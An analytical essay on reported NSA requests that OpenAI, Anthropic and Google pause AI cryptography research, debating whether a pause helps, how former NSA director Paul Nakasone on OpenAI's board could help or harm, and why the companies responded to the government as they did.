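*The New York Times*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had warned researchers in mid-November that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". According to the same article, two people familiar with the findings said these findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects most websites and online banking.

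Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. They defended such research as a way to give defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it would not stop adversaries.

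Two days later, a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei had found it unclear whether all the companies complied. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency then said it was not slowing AI. But DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that it did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The NSA's statement could be true even if it had asked three companies to stop one kind of research. The pause is therefore well reported but not officially confirmed.

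### Whether a pause helps

The case for a pause is that an attack is dangerous until defenders replace the method it breaks, and replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, in the first half of 2027. Many banks and hospitals will take longer, so a stolen paper describing a working attack would do far more damage in 2027 than in 2032.

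Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) welcomes closer coordination between AI developers and security agencies. She accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose, but distinguishes such care from slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in people trusting cryptography, but her argument is the standard view in her field.

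The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, since nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, according to one source, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Comparing the two figures overstates the setback, because Anthropic stopped one line of research and kept improving its models. The pause may also deprive defenders of two months of learning which systems to replace first, which is more worrying.

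According to Reuters, the NSA has been considering more permanent rules that might require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency insist on seeing any significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

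### How a former NSA director could help or harm

None of these reports mentions Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director on OpenAI's board. No public evidence shows whether he advised OpenAI on the request, contacted the agency about it or stayed out of it.

Nakasone could help most by explaining what the NSA wants. The agency breaks foreign codes and also protects American ones, and a newly discovered software flaw is useful for both. If an OpenAI model found a flaw in software that banks around the world use, the NSA might ask the company to keep quiet for six months. The agency might need that time to help the banks repair the flaw, or it might want to read foreign messages before anyone else notices it. The government has a formal process for choosing between disclosing a flaw and exploiting it. Nakasone, unlike most directors, would know to ask whether the government had followed that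 process, who had signed the decision, and when the secrecy would end.

He could also be a trusted go-between for OpenAI and the NSA. The restrictions on his lobbying the agency had expired by the autumn, so he could lawfully phone to check that a request came from someone with authority, or to tell officials that OpenAI found it unreasonable. They would be more likely to believe a former director who told them a pause was doing harm. However, the agency has changed since he left, and Trump dismissed his successor in 2025, so his contacts may be less useful than they appear.

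The same experience could also do harm. Nakasone worked for much of his career on the premise that the NSA should learn of such weaknesses first, so he may find a request natural that would alarm a cryptographer. Without doing anything improper, he could tell the board that the agency's concern was reasonable. Few directors would feel able to contradict him about the NSA, and he could not reveal any classified facts behind his opinion. The board would then depend on one person's judgement, much as Theranos's did.

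A clearance rule would make this worse, because if only cleared people could see OpenAI's most sensitive cryptography work, most directors could no longer oversee it. Nakasone would be an obvious candidate to oversee it for them, and they would have to rely on his account. The government would also decide whether he kept his clearance, as it did for the officials whose clearances Trump revoked. A board in that position would do better with at least two cleared directors, one of whom had never worked for the NSA.

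The limited evidence on outcomes does not suggest that Nakasone made OpenAI more compliant. Anthropic had no former NSA director on its board, though Dave Luber, who had led the agency's cybersecurity work, was on its advisory council. Reuters reported that Anthropic paused in October, before OpenAI gave its researchers their instruction in mid-November. The order means little because the agency may have approached the companies at different times, but both reportedly reached the same result.

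Altman was willing to defer to the government. In a podcast released just after the joint statement, he said the government would set "the rules of engagement" for this work and would need "a new level of closeness" with the industry (Ingham, 2026, *Altman says US government will set rules for AI cryptography work*). He also said the government was right to treat the decision as its own. This is hard to reconcile with the joint statement's defence of continued research, though a company can believe that the government has the right to decide and still hope that it decides differently. Altman has his own commercial and legal reasons to stay on good terms with the government, though people who distrust Nakasone's appointment may see Nakasone's influence in these remarks.

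### Why the companies answered as they did

Company policy best explains Anthropic's two answers. The Pentagon wanted the company to abandon limits it had written into its contract and defended in public. The NSA wanted it to hold back a dangerous capability, which is close to what Anthropic tells other developers to do. Policy explains less about OpenAI, whose stated limits covered the same two subjects as Anthropic's. OpenAI differed mainly in accepting the law as the test of what the Pentagon could do and relying on technical controls for the rest.

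Anthropic's commercial interests, however, favored giving in to the Pentagon. Its contract there was worth up to $200 million, about 1.2 per cent of the $16.3 billion in revenue it reported for the first half of 2026, so it could afford to lose the contract. But Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. If that had stood, it could have ended the company's dealings with Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power. Pausing cryptography research cost far less, because neither developer earns much from breaking codes.

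Politics probably explains why the government treated the refusal so harshly. White House officials had criticised Anthropic's support for AI regulation since 2025, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a fund supporting Trump. There is no evidence that the donation influenced the contract. Still, the Pentagon could have ended Anthropic's contract without labelling the company a risk, and the California court found that the government had acted in retaliation. A Republican president appointed all three Washington judges, so their disagreement does not follow party lines. In December, despite its hostility to Anthropic, the White House promoted the joint statement that the company had signed, because officials wanted the company's cooperation on encryption.

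The presence of former officials explains the least about how the two companies fared. If former officials made companies comply with the government or protected them from it, Anthropic, which had a whole council of them, should have accepted the Pentagon's terms or been treated more gently. Two companies are too few to rule out smaller effects, and former officials might have influenced how OpenAI wrote its agreement. Its terms let the Pentagon say it had not given a private company a veto and let OpenAI say it had kept its limits. Mulligan had the right experience to draft such terms, but OpenAI has not said who did.
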